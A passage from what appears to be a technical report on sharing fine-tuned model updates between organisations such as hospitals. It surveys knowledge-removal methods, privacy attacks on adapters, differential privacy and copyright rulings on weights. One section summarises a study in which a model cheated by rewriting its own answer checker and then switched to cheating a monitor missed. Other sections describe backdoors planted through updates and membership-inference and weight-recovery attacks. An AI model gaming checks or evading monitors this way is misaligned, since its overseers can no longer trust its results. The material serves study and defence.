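In ordinary training, every example can change every weight, so knowledge of one subject spreads through the network. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that lets the trainer decide which weights each example may change. The method multiplies the error signal by a mask, usually of ones and zeros, as the signal passes back through the network. An example on a restricted subject then mainly changes the part of the network set aside for that subject, though the whole network still helps to produce the output. After training, the researchers delete the part they set aside.

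In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues (2024) routed only the word "California" to one of the many numbers that pass between layers. After training, "California" had the strongest connection to that number, but "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also ranked near the top. They call this absorption. Once part of the network handles a subject, the model also uses that part for related material and has less need to learn the material elsewhere. This helps a sender who has labelled only some of the unwanted data, but deleting one concept may also damage related ones.

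They also tried the method on a language model with 0.7 billion parameters, routing 20 words related to viruses and genetics. Deleting the set-aside part raised the loss by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so it initially did at least as much harm to the model's handling of ordinary text. The researchers repaired the model with 32 training steps on ordinary text, then tried to restore the biology by training on two of the hazardous texts. The loss was then 0.18 above its original level for biology and 0.03 above it for ordinary text. The model had lost some of the biology, but this brief training had reversed almost nine-tenths of the increase in loss on biology.

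Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed an improved version called selective gradient masking. It treats three groups of training data differently:

- Examples labelled as unwanted change only the set-aside weights.
- For some of the wanted examples, the program switches the set-aside weights off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- The remaining examples, including any unwanted ones that nobody has labelled, train the whole network in the usual way.

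They trained a language model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer they set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another that also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then calculated how much less computing an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss on each subject.

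| | Selective gradient masking | Biology articles left out | Related articles left out too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setback in biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Setback in medicine, chemistry and environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| Setback in general knowledge | 5% | None (10% gain) | None (15% gain) |
| Biology text needed to relearn the subject | 92 million tokens | 85 million | 92 million |

After deletion, the masked model predicted biology text about as well as an ordinary model trained with 1% of the compute. Its performance on other subjects also fell, mostly on those related to biology. The filtered models gained general knowledge because the freed training time went to other articles.

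Retraining restored the masked model's biology knowledge slowly. A model altered after training by a conventional unlearning method needed only 13 million tokens to recover, a seventh as many. The masked model may resist retraining partly because it is slightly worse at everything. When Shilov and colleagues retrained a filtered model with equally poor general knowledge, it recovered at a similar pace to the masked model in the later stages.

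A further experiment measured how much unlabelled material leaks into the weights that remain. The researchers trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with some of the Spanish left unlabelled, and then tried to remove the Spanish. With 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, the finished model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leak of about 0.7%. The leak shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. The models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers measured how well they predicted text but not how well they performed tasks.

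### From whole models to updates

These researchers trained their models from scratch. A sender making an update starts from a base model that both parties already hold. Masking can only affect what the update adds and can't remove what the base model has already learned.

A sender who can label all its data correctly may gain little from gradient routing over training an adapter on the agreed data alone. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave each sensitive subject (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp) its own small module beside every feed-forward block of a language model. Deleting the module removes the subject, much as deleting an expert does in FlexOlmo. They compared these modules with ordinary LoRA adapters, each trained on one subject plus some general text and added to a frozen model that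 had seen none of the sensitive subjects. In models with 800 million parameters, both approaches performed nearly as well as training a separate model for each permitted combination of subjects.

When the researchers labelled only half the data, the modules removed sensitive knowledge better than adapters did. With the sensitive modules deleted, the model predicted text on those subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. With adapters, it matched an ordinary model 85% of the way through, because the frozen model had learned the subjects from the unlabelled half. The modules also worked well together, while adapters generally performed worse when several were added at once.

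Much of what helps a model with one subject comes from other subjects, which may explain why the figure for a removed subject is as high as 60%. In a test on children's stories sorted by theme, a model that had never seen the stories about deadlines still predicted them as well as an ordinary model did 65% of the way through training. Excluding a subject removes only what the model can't work out from the remaining texts. Roland and colleagues accept that when two abilities overlap substantially, no method may be able to separate them cleanly.

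In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the closest experiment to an exchange of updates. They froze a base language model and trained two additions to it together, one to keep and one to throw away. (They call both adapters, though each consists of extra units in the feed-forward blocks, not a low-rank change.) The model played an arithmetic game in which it also submitted the program that checked its answer, so it could cheat by rewriting the check. An automatic monitor recognised one form of cheating and missed the others. Flagged examples changed only the disposable addition, while the rest changed both.

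With both additions in place, a model with 8 billion parameters cheated in the recognisable way on up to 38% of problems. After the researchers deleted the disposable addition, the model hardly cheated, and its rate of honest solutions was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Penalising the flagged cheating worked much less well, because the model switched to a form of cheating that the monitor missed and used it on about 26% of problems. The method also worked well on a model with 32 billion parameters, but Ward and colleagues ran each method only once at that size.

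The researchers describe several ways deletion can fail. Unflagged examples train both additions, so a useful skill may end up in the disposable one and be deleted with it. The model may also cheat so consistently during training that it produces no honest work to learn from. If the missed forms of cheating differ too much from the flagged ones, they can remain in the addition that the researchers keep.

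The first hospital might use this arrangement for reports that contain patients' names, since software for finding names always misses some. It would send only the part it meant to keep. But absorption may help less here than it did with cheating. Learning one patient's name does little to help predict another's, so the disposable part would be less likely to absorb the names that the software missed.

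### Confining training to named features

Gradient routing controls where the model stores what it learns. A sender can also try to control which internal features the training changes. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions. CLIP turns each picture into a list of numbers, called its representation. A sparse autoencoder trained on the base model expresses this representation as a few active features.

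After ordinary, unrestricted fine-tuning, only 19% of the base model's active features were still active, although some of this drop may reflect the autoencoder's poor fit to the changed model. Penalising the size of the change in the representations kept them almost the same overall and raised the share to 67%, but a third of the features still changed.

Their method, SAE-FT, adds two penalties to the training loss for each picture:

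change outside the features = ‖Δr − W Δs‖²

use of new features = (1/p) Σ (1 − mₖ)|sₖ|

Here Δr is the change in the picture's representation, Δs is the change in its feature strengths, and W converts features back into a representation. There are p features, and sₖ is the strength of feature k in the fine-tuned model. The value of mₖ is 1 if the base model used that feature for the same picture, and 0 otherwise. The first penalty grows when the autoencoder's features can't account for the change. The second grows when the fine-tuned model uses a feature that was inactive in the base model for that picture.

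Suppose the base model mistakes a fire engine for a pickup truck. Fine-tuning can correct this without penalty by strengthening the "ladder" feature and weakening the "red paint" feature, because both were already active. Morelli and colleagues report that the method matches or beats the best earlier methods on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, and on versions of it with unfamiliar kinds of images.

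The published rule is meant to produce a model that copes well with unfamiliar pictures, so it permits whichever features the base model used. Two organisations could instead agree on a list and set mₖ to 1 only for the features on it. This would still only penalise other features, not ban them, and the penalty would apply only to the pictures used in training. The published rule also lets existing features change strength freely. The "toxic persona" feature that spread from insecure code to other questions already existed in the base model, so if it was even slightly active on the training examples, the rule would not have stopped training from strengthening it.

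Concept ablation fine-tuning, a method for language models, blocks chosen directions instead. The trainer first finds a direction v in the activations that represents an unwanted concept, perhaps with a sparse autoencoder. During fine-tuning, the program removes that direction from the activations h at a chosen layer:

h′ = h − (v · h)v

where v has length 1. The model then can't reduce its loss by using v at that layer, so training has no reason to strengthen it there. Once training ends, the program stops removing the direction. A sender worried about emergent misalignment could block the "toxic persona" in this way. Unlike a list of permitted features, though, a list of blocked ones does nothing about an unwanted feature that nobody thought of. The model may also learn the same behaviour through another direction or in a later layer.

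### An update that acts only on its own task

The second hospital's request for radiology "and nothing else" has a close mathematical counterpart called weight disentanglement. An update with this property changes the model's behaviour on its own task and nowhere else, even after someone merges it with other updates. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, state it as follows for updates Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on, each with its own task:

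f(x; θ₀ + Σ λₜΔₜ) = f(x; θ₀ + λᵢΔᵢ) if x belongs to task i

f(x; θ₀ + Σ λₜΔₜ) = f(x; θ₀) if x belongs to none of the tasks

Here f(x; θ) is the output of a model with weights θ for the input x. If someone asks about a tax return, the updated model should answer exactly as the base model would. A backdoor with a trigger outside radiology would violate this condition. But the definition doesn't restrict what an update does within its own task, and patients' names would be most likely to appear in answers to questions about scans.

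For small updates, the condition becomes J(x)Δ ≈ 0 for every input x outside the task, where J(x) again measures how much each output changes when each weight changes. Liu, Yin and colleagues prove that this holds if different tasks rely on entirely separate features, and that the columns of the base model's weight matrices used for different tasks are then at right angles to each other. Real tasks usually share features, so the researchers add a penalty, OrthoReg, that pushes the columns of each update matrix towards right angles during fine-tuning. The small update decomposed earlier has columns (3, 4) and (0, 5), which are 37 degrees apart, so OrthoReg would penalise it.

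They report that this consistently improves merged models. Their evidence for the theory is that most pairs of columns in CLIP's weight matrices are close to right angles. This is weak support, because two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, the width of that version of CLIP, are typically within about two degrees of a right angle anyway. A rank-16 LoRA adapter that changes the response to thousands of inputs also can't fully follow the rule, because a rank-16 matrix can have at most 16 non-zero columns that are all at right angles to each other.

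Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, penalise J(x)Δ itself. Averaged over the inputs that the update should leave alone, its squared size is

mean ‖J(x)Δ‖² = ΔᵀGΔ, where G = mean[ J(x)ᵀJ(x) ]

The same matrix, G, appeared in the mathematical argument about subliminal learning. It records which changes to the weights would affect the model's outputs on those inputs. Whoever holds the inputs can compute G once and share it instead of the inputs. The second hospital could compute it from prompts that the model should keep refusing, and the first hospital could then use it as a penalty while training on its own reports. Neither hospital would have to send its texts to the other.

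The full matrix G is too large to use, because it would have about 281 trillion entries for a single 4096 by 4096 weight matrix. Porrello and colleagues approximate it with two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other describing how the layer's outputs affect the model's outputs. Together these hold 33.6 million numbers. They also merge the summaries for several tasks into one, so that the resources needed don't grow with each new task. In image classification with CLIP, they report better results than earlier methods for both adding and subtracting updates. The merged models also depended less on the choice of λ.

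The formula is exact only for a model whose output changes in strict proportion to its weights, so the training mainly uses a simplified version of the network that behaves this way. A summary computed from a sample of refusals would protect only refusals similar to those in the sample.

### Cutting a finished update

OrthoReg and the curvature penalty both depend on the sender, because they work during training. A recipient can apply the method in Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, to updates it already has. The method needs at least two, and it separates what they share from what is unique to each:

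1. Use singular value decomposition to find the output directions of each update matrix.
2. Look for directions that both updates use. The score is the squared cosine of the angle between them, and the researchers accept anything above 0.85, which means an angle of less than about 23 degrees.
3. Project each update onto the common directions to get its shared part.
4. Subtract the shared part from the update to get its unique part.

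Damirchi and colleagues took a language model update trained to produce toxic text and subtracted only its unique part from the model. They report that this reduced toxicity by 47% on one benchmark and preserved general knowledge. Subtracting the whole update also damaged general knowledge.

Simple addition of CLIP updates for eight image-classification tasks gave an average accuracy of 69.0%, compared with 90.5% for eight separate models. Giving the shared parts their own coefficients raised the average to 73.6%, but accuracy on one set of handwritten digits fell from 97.3% to 88.5%.

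The part that the updates share may leave out wanted concepts and include unwanted ones. Suppose the second hospital had radiology adapters from five hospitals. Most of what they shared might well be radiology, while the unique parts might contain information about one hospital's patients or one sender's backdoor. But one hospital's expertise in children's scans would also be unique to its adapter, and all five could share a fault if the same model had written their training reports. The method also has trouble with full fine-tuning, because the output directions of a full-rank update can fill the whole space. Everything then counts as shared unless the recipient first discards the weaker directions.

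Even a recipient that knows exactly which direction is unwanted may not be able to remove it cleanly. Take a layer with two outputs. The wanted skill shifts them by (5, 0). The unwanted content acts along the direction u = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and shifts them by 2u = (1.2, 1.6). The recipient sees only the total, (6.2, 1.6), and projects out u:

(6.2, 1.6) · (0.6, 0.8) = 5

(6.2, 1.6) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4)

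Nothing remains along u, but the skill's effect on the first output has fallen from 5 to 3.2, a loss of 36%, and the second output now shifts by −2.4 when it should not move at all. Of the 5 units that the projection removed, 3 belonged to the skill, because the skill points partly along u. An update containing only the skill, (5, 0), would also have become (3.2, −2.4), so the projection does the same damage to the skill whether or not there was anything unwanted to remove.

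When an unwanted direction is removed from an update, the share of a skill that survives along its own direction is sin²θ, where θ is the angle between the two directions. This is 100% at 90 degrees, 75% at 60 degrees and 25% at 30 degrees. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles, so removing one barely weakens the other. The loss is greatest for closely related concepts, such as how to describe a collapsed lung and which patient had one.

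A recipient that also knew the direction of the skill could calculate that the total contains 5 units of skill and 2 of unwanted content, and subtract only the unwanted content. This works only if the update contains nothing else.

### Checking that the sender applied a method

Most of these methods ask the recipient to trust the sender, at least in part.

| Method | Tested on | Selectivity | Performance lost | What the recipient can check |
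|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | Small language models | Removes a labelled subject and some of its neighbours | 5% setback in general knowledge, 38% in related subjects | Nothing about the masks |
| Disposable addition | Language models | Good if missed cases resemble flagged ones | Sometimes worse at the task than with other methods | Nothing about the deleted part |
| SAE-FT | Image model | Discourages new features but lets old ones change strength | Little reported | Which features change on its own inputs |
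| Concept ablation fine-tuning | Language models | Blocks only the chosen directions | Depends on overlap with the wanted skill | Strength of those directions on its own inputs |
| OrthoReg | Image model | Reduces interference without regard to content | Reported gains after merging | Angles between the update's columns |
| Curvature penalty | Image model | Protects inputs like those in the summary | Reported gains after merging | Change in outputs on its own inputs |
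| Shared and unique parts | Language and image models | Separates by direction, not by meaning | Varies by task | Everything, since it does the work itself |

If a sender deletes a disposable part before handing over the file, the recipient cannot tell from the file that the part ever existed. A training proof could in principle cover the masks too, but the masks follow labels that the sender assigns, so the proof would have the same weakness as the quotas described earlier.

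Properties that a recipient can measure are more useful, because they don't depend on how the sender trained the update. The second hospital can run both models on its own reports and see which features have changed, without relying on the first hospital's account of the training. Like the other comparisons, this one could miss a change that appears only when the input contains a trigger.

If the hospital projects out a direction u itself, it can check the result exactly by multiplying the trimmed update by u. A product of zero proves that the update no longer writes along u in that layer. The same content may still reach the output through another direction or layer, so the hospital has to retest the trimmed model for the behaviour it wanted to remove and the skill it wanted to keep.

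## What does the sender reveal by handing over an update?

The second hospital needs access to the update to check it, and the same access lets it look for information about the first hospital's patients. Because it also holds the base model, it can see exactly what the training changed. With both, a recipient can often tell what kind of data an update came from, and sometimes whether a particular record was included. The sender can reduce the risk by adding noise during training or keeping the update hidden, but noise makes the model less accurate and a hidden update is hard to audit.

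### What an update reveals about its training data

The general subject of the training data is the easiest thing to learn from an update. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, trained 36 adapters for a small Qwen model on 18 public datasets, which covered medicine, code, maths, stories and languages other than English. Classifiers then predicted the subject of adapters from datasets that were not in the classifiers' own training data, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. They were right 64% of the time using the models' answers to neutral requests such as "Describe your morning routine", 61% using activations, and 42% using statistics of the weights, though with so few datasets the 42% could be luck. Classifiers trained on an adapter from every dataset could also match a new adapter to its dataset almost perfectly, even when the two adapters from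 that dataset had learned from mostly different examples.

An update can also show how much data the sender trained it on. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) estimated the number of pictures used to train adapters for image models, with an average error of 0.36 pictures on a collection of more than 2,000 adapters. The overall size of the weight changes was a good guide to the number of pictures, though it is a poor guide to whether an update contains a backdoor.

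Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, tried to find a substitute for the sender's training data. They assumed that the recipient has the base and fine-tuned weights and knows how the sender trained the model, but has none of the data. Their method searches public text for passages that would move the base model's weights in the same direction as the update. They tested each selection by training a new model on it. In the sorting tasks below, the sender's model labelled the passages.

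| What the sender's model had learned | 1,000 random passages | 1,000 selected passages | Sender's own data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news into 4 categories | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 categories | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Judging film reviews | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| Predicting web text (perplexity, lower is better) | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |

A model trained on the selected passages learned much of the same skill, but the passages resembled the real data only slightly more than random passages did. On the news task, vocabulary overlap rose only from 82% to 85%. The first hospital's reports are not public, so a search like this could not find them, though it might find published radiology texts that the second hospital could use to train a different model. Morris and colleagues think an attacker might be able to locate private records that had already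 leaked into the public collection.

### Was this patient's report in the training data?

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. The answer can itself be sensitive, since anyone who learns that a patient's report was in a set of lung cancer scans also learns the diagnosis. Most attacks rely on the fact that a model usually predicts text it was trained on slightly better than similar text it wasn't trained on.

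Some text is easy to predict whether or not the model trained on it, so an attacker trying to identify training records benefits from knowing how well the base model predicted the same text. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) tested such attacks on Llama 2 adapters trained on three datasets, including 8,000 medical exam questions. An attack's score is the chance that it ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training data, so 0.5 is guessing. On the exam questions, the best attack that ignored the base model scored 0.689, and the best one that used it scored 0.775.

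These results came after three passes through the data. After ten passes, the best scores approached 1, so a sender who trains for too long takes a much larger risk. Ran and colleagues also found that heavy dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, lowered the best score by up to 0.154 and did little harm to the model.

Even a score well above 0.5 may not let an attacker identify anyone with confidence. *JUMP* (2026) describes an attack on diffusion language models, which write by filling in gaps instead of adding one word after another. The attack scored 0.675 on one set of adapted models. With its threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of records outside the training data, it correctly flagged 6.6% of the records in it. If 100 of 10,000 local patients were in the first hospital's data, the attack would flag about 7 of them at those rates, along with 99 people who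 were not. A stronger attack on the same kind of model, described in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* (2026), scored 0.850 and flagged 58.6% of training records at a false alarm rate of 10%. It would flag about 59 of the 100 patients and 990 other people.

### When the base model is also a secret

The two hospitals share a base model, so neither can learn it from the other. But some developers release only fine-tuned versions of a model and keep the original private, perhaps because it has had no safety training. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) showed that an attacker can recover the original weights from several such versions. If the developer made each version by merging a LoRA adapter into the original model, every version is the same weights plus a different low-rank change. With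 enough versions, an attacker can separate the shared weights from the changes.

Five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, taken from a public marketplace, were enough to recover a model that drew almost the same pictures as the original. For the language model Mistral 7B, the same calculation used 8 versions from one stage of fine-tuning and 12 from another. It needed no training data and took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics processors.

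Merging does not hide the adapters either, because an attacker who has recovered the base model can subtract it from each version. Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence, but they did not extend the attack to fully fine-tuned models.

### Differential privacy and what it costs

Differential privacy limits what any recipient can learn about one training record, including a recipient whose attack nobody has thought of yet. A training procedure M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

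Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The privacy budget, ε, limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Suppose the second hospital thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular report was in the training data. Ignoring δ, the update can raise its confidence to at most 52.5% if ε is 0.1, 73% if ε is 1, and 99.97% if ε is 8.

To mask the influence of any one example, the training program limits how far that example can push the weights in a step, then adds enough random noise to hide a push of that size. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, note that the total noise grows with the number of weights being trained, so they confine training to a small number of directions. Using a LoRA adapter also helps because it trains fewer weights.

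They also describe two general properties that matter in an exchange. First, nothing the recipient later does to the update can weaken the guarantee, as long as it has no other access to the private data. Second, the budgets for successive updates add up. If the first hospital sends 20 updates trained on the same reports, each with ε = 0.5, the simple rule gives a total ε of 10.

Differential privacy's guarantee covers one record at a time. If k records contain the same information, the factor e^ε becomes roughly e^(kε), which is about 22,000 for ten records at ε = 1. Differential privacy therefore can't be relied on to hide a concept that many records share. Zheng and colleagues explain that it is meant to let people learn about a population without exposing any individual in it.

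The hospital's update can therefore carry the radiology vocabulary, as both sides want, but it can also carry a systematic error or a backdoor taught by several hundred examples. A patient with 30 reports has much less protection than a patient with one, unless the hospital counts all of a patient's reports as a single record. A drug company's most valuable secret may be a chemical structure that appears in hundreds of its compounds, and differential privacy does not guarantee that such a structure stays hidden.

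Noise also makes it harder for a model to learn facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. They had the models write articles on topics from the training data and measured the share of claims that the real articles supported.

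| Model | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Most of the AI topics were too recent for the base model to know. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its score on them by 4.8 points, while private fine-tuning raised it by less than one point at ε = 16 and not at all at ε = 8. When the private models had not learned a fact, they tended to make one up, which would be worse in a hospital than leaving it out. In a separate experiment, a fact had to appear several times before a private model learned it. Under stricter privacy budgets, the models failed to learn even facts that appeared much more often, so a shared concept may also be lost.

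A budget of 8 does not stop every attack either. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) attacked adapters for Pythia 1B. The table gives average scores for training text similar to the base model's pretraining data.

| What the attacker compares the model with | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adapted model trained on other data from the same source | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
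| The base model | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Any recipient can make the second comparison, but at ε = 8 it does little better than guessing. The first comparison is the stronger attack and needs data like the sender's. The second hospital could come close to it using its own radiology reports. Marek and colleagues recommend privacy budgets below ε = 0.1, far stricter than those that erased most of GPT-J's gain in factual accuracy. The experiments used different models and data, so the exact trade-off for a hospital is unknown. In *JUMP*, ε = 10 was enough to reduce the attack to near chance, but it raised the model's perplexity from 4.66 to 7.89, and ε = 1 raised it to 18.67.

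### Adding updates together without seeing them

When several organisations contribute to one model, the recipient may need only the total of their updates. Secure aggregation reveals the total and hides the individual updates. Each pair of senders agrees on a random number for every weight, and one adds it to its update while the other subtracts it. Sender i transmits

Δᵢ + Σ mᵢⱼ (over j > i) − Σ mⱼᵢ (over j < i)

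where mᵢⱼ is the number that senders i and j share. Suppose three companies want to change a weight by 3, 5 and −1. The first and second agree on 40, the first and third on 17, and the second and third on 25. They send 60, −10 and −43, which add up to 7, the same total as the original changes. Real systems use a form of arithmetic that makes each transmitted number look completely random.

Masking gives two hospitals no protection from each other, because either can subtract its own update from the total. Among five companies, any four could pool their updates and recover the fifth company's in the same way. The total may also leak information about individual records. *PermDoRA* (2026) reports that adapters merged by ordinary averaging were all vulnerable to membership inference. Senders can add noise to their updates before masking them, so that the total satisfies differential privacy.

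Secure aggregation also prevents the recipient from auditing any one sender's update. If five companies' updates are averaged, one company could plant a backdoor at full strength by multiplying its update by five before masking it. The recipient might find the backdoor by testing the combined model, but could not tell which company planted it or subtract that company's update.

One way to get some of both is to have each sender prove something about its hidden update. The zero-knowledge drift proofs described earlier suit this purpose because the checker never needs to see the weights. RoFL, a system for federated learning, uses such proofs to enforce a size limit on each update. A tight enough limit would stop a company from multiplying its update by five, but small updates can hold backdoors too. A training proof could in principle also cover a hidden update, but it would take much more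 computation.

Another compromise is to add up the updates in small groups and audit each group's total. With 100 senders in ten groups of ten, a bad total would narrow the source to ten senders. Smaller groups would narrow it further but hide each update less well.

### Letting the auditor see only the results

An enclave can keep the first hospital's update secret from the second hospital, and the second hospital's test prompts secret from the first. Each hospital loads its own material. The enclave then runs an agreed program, attests to it as described earlier, and releases only the results both hospitals have agreed to release. Because the first hospital never sees the prompts, it can't train on them, so the second hospital can reuse them for the next update. OpenMined has run pilots of inspections like this with AI evaluators.

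The hospitals have to choose carefully what the enclave releases. A pass rate reveals little, but some of the most useful audits produce much more detailed output. A list of the words that an update makes more likely, for example, could include a patient's name. Detailed output can also let the auditor copy the update.

*VeilTune* (2026) demonstrates this kind of copying in a related setting, where one party owns the data and another owns the adapter being trained on it. Several cryptographic protocols for such training reveal some intermediate values to the data owner. The researchers used these values to build working copies of the adapter under every protocol they tested. Where the protocol revealed internal activations, the copy agreed with the original on more than 99% of inputs in two tests that involved judging reviews. The attack did not contradict the protocols' security proofs,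 because they allowed those values to be revealed.

Inspection in an enclave works best before the recipient accepts an update. If the second hospital then installs the update on its own computers, it has the weights and can attack them for as long as it likes. To keep the weights secret permanently, the hospitals would have to run the model inside the enclave as well.

### A model that nobody holds in full

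*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes that participants train and run a model together without any of them ever having all the weights. Each participant's computer holds one block of consecutive layers and passes its results to the next. The aim is to prevent anyone from leaving with a copy, so that the group can charge for access and share the income.

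A participant could still try to collect the blocks one at a time by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names. To prevent this, the system regularly changes the weights of neighbouring blocks together. If V holds the last weights of one block and U the first weights of the next, the system picks a random invertible matrix T and replaces V with VT and U with T⁻¹U. The two changes cancel out, as they do in different files that describe the same adapter.

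Suppose one block multiplies its input by 6 and the next multiplies by 5, so together they multiply by 30. After a change with T = 2, they multiply by 12 and 2.5. After a second change, with T = 4, they multiply by 48 and 0.625. Both pairs still give 30, but someone who combined the 12 from the first pair with the 0.625 from the second would get 7.5.

Long and colleagues tried this on two language models with about half a billion and one billion parameters. After 10,000 changes at full numerical precision, perplexity had shifted by less than 0.01. Making a change every 30 seconds slowed the running model by 3% and used 10% more graphics memory. An attacker who joined mismatched blocks and retrained the result needed at least 60% of the text required to train a model from scratch.

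The protection depends on a large group in which any attacker controls only a small part of the computing power. By the researchers' approximation, an attacker with a fraction p of the computers has a chance of about

(T − 2)(3pR)^S

of collecting a matching set, where T is now the number of changes, R the number of copies of each block, and S the number of blocks. With 0.1% of the computers, ten copies of each of eight blocks, and a million changes, the chance is below one in a million. In a consortium of five drug companies, each might control a fifth of the computers, and the formula would offer no useful assurance.

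The scheme protects the weights but is not meant to protect the training data, which Long and colleagues expect could be public. It also rules out most audits that compare weights. No auditor could assemble the whole model, and even a participant could not find what training changed in its own block just by subtracting the base model's weights, because the random changes would be much larger than those from training. Auditors could still send prompts to the running model and test its answers.

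## Who owns an update, and what may the recipient do with it?

Once the second hospital has the update on its own computers, the first hospital has to rely on the law to limit what the second does with it. Copyright is an uncertain basis for this, because it is doubtful that anyone owns a copyright in the weights themselves, and courts have disagreed about whether weights contain copies of the works used in training. A sender therefore depends mostly on secrecy and on its contract with the recipient. If the recipient merges the update into another model, it is difficult to prove a breach of that contract and even more difficult to reverse its effects.

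### Do weights contain copies of the training data?

Two courts ruled on this within a week of each other in November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, had sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine German songs. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, a question as simple as "What are the lyrics to the song [title]?" could make ChatGPT reproduce long passages almost word for word. Both sides accepted that OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics.

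PwC's *LG München* explains that the judges compared the answers with the original lyrics and ruled out chance because the lyrics were too long and complex. They held that the models contained the lyrics in a reproducible form and that this was copying, even if the models stored them only as probabilities. GEMA did not have to show which weights held which words. OpenAI also could not rely on the exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) reports that the exception covered the copies OpenAI made while preparing its training data, but not the training of the model.

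In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, Getty dropped its claim about copying during training after witnesses testified that all the training took place on servers outside the UK. It still argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy", which Stability had brought into the country by offering it for download.

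Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument in a judgment published by the National Archives. She accepted that a file with no physical form, such as one stored in the cloud, can be an infringing copy. But the file counts only if it has contained a copy of the work at some point, and she found that Stable Diffusion's weights had "never contained or stored an infringing copy".

The two courts disagree less than the results suggest. The Munich case involved a model that reproduced the lyrics. The London judge had to decide whether a model that stores no copies is itself an infringing copy because its developer used copies to make it. A court could accept her answer and still find that weights that reproduce a text have stored it.

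The legal status of a weight update would therefore depend largely on whether the updated model can reproduce protected text that the base model could not. The second hospital has both models, so it can test this for any text it suspects. The update cannot reproduce text on its own because it works only when added to the base model, and neither court considered a file of that kind. The Munich court's reasoning suggests that splitting the model into two files would be a weak defence, because GEMA did not have to find the lyrics in any particular weights.

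Neither ruling is final. OpenAI has appealed. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reports the company's argument that models learn statistical relationships and do not keep copies that anyone can simply retrieve. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending before the Higher Regional Court.

The same Munich chamber has since ruled against Suno, which runs a music generator. DATEV's *Urteil GEMA gegen SUNO* describes how GEMA entered the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, with no instructions about melody or harmony. The judges again found copies in both the model and its output. This decision, too, was still open to appeal, according to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Gericht* (2026).

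The High Court gave Getty permission to appeal in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), a short ruling after the main judgment. The judge called the issue a pure question of law on which reasonable lawyers may differ. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the hearing, and Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) describes the appeal as ongoing.

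The outcome matters to recipients. The judge also said that if she was wrong, downloading the weights in the UK would count as importing them, but using a model that runs on servers abroad would not. A British hospital that downloaded an update could then be liable itself if it had reason to believe that the file was an infringing copy.

American courts have mostly asked instead whether the training was fair use. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) notes that the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case brought by authors, did not analyse whether the weights were copies.

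### Who owns the numbers?

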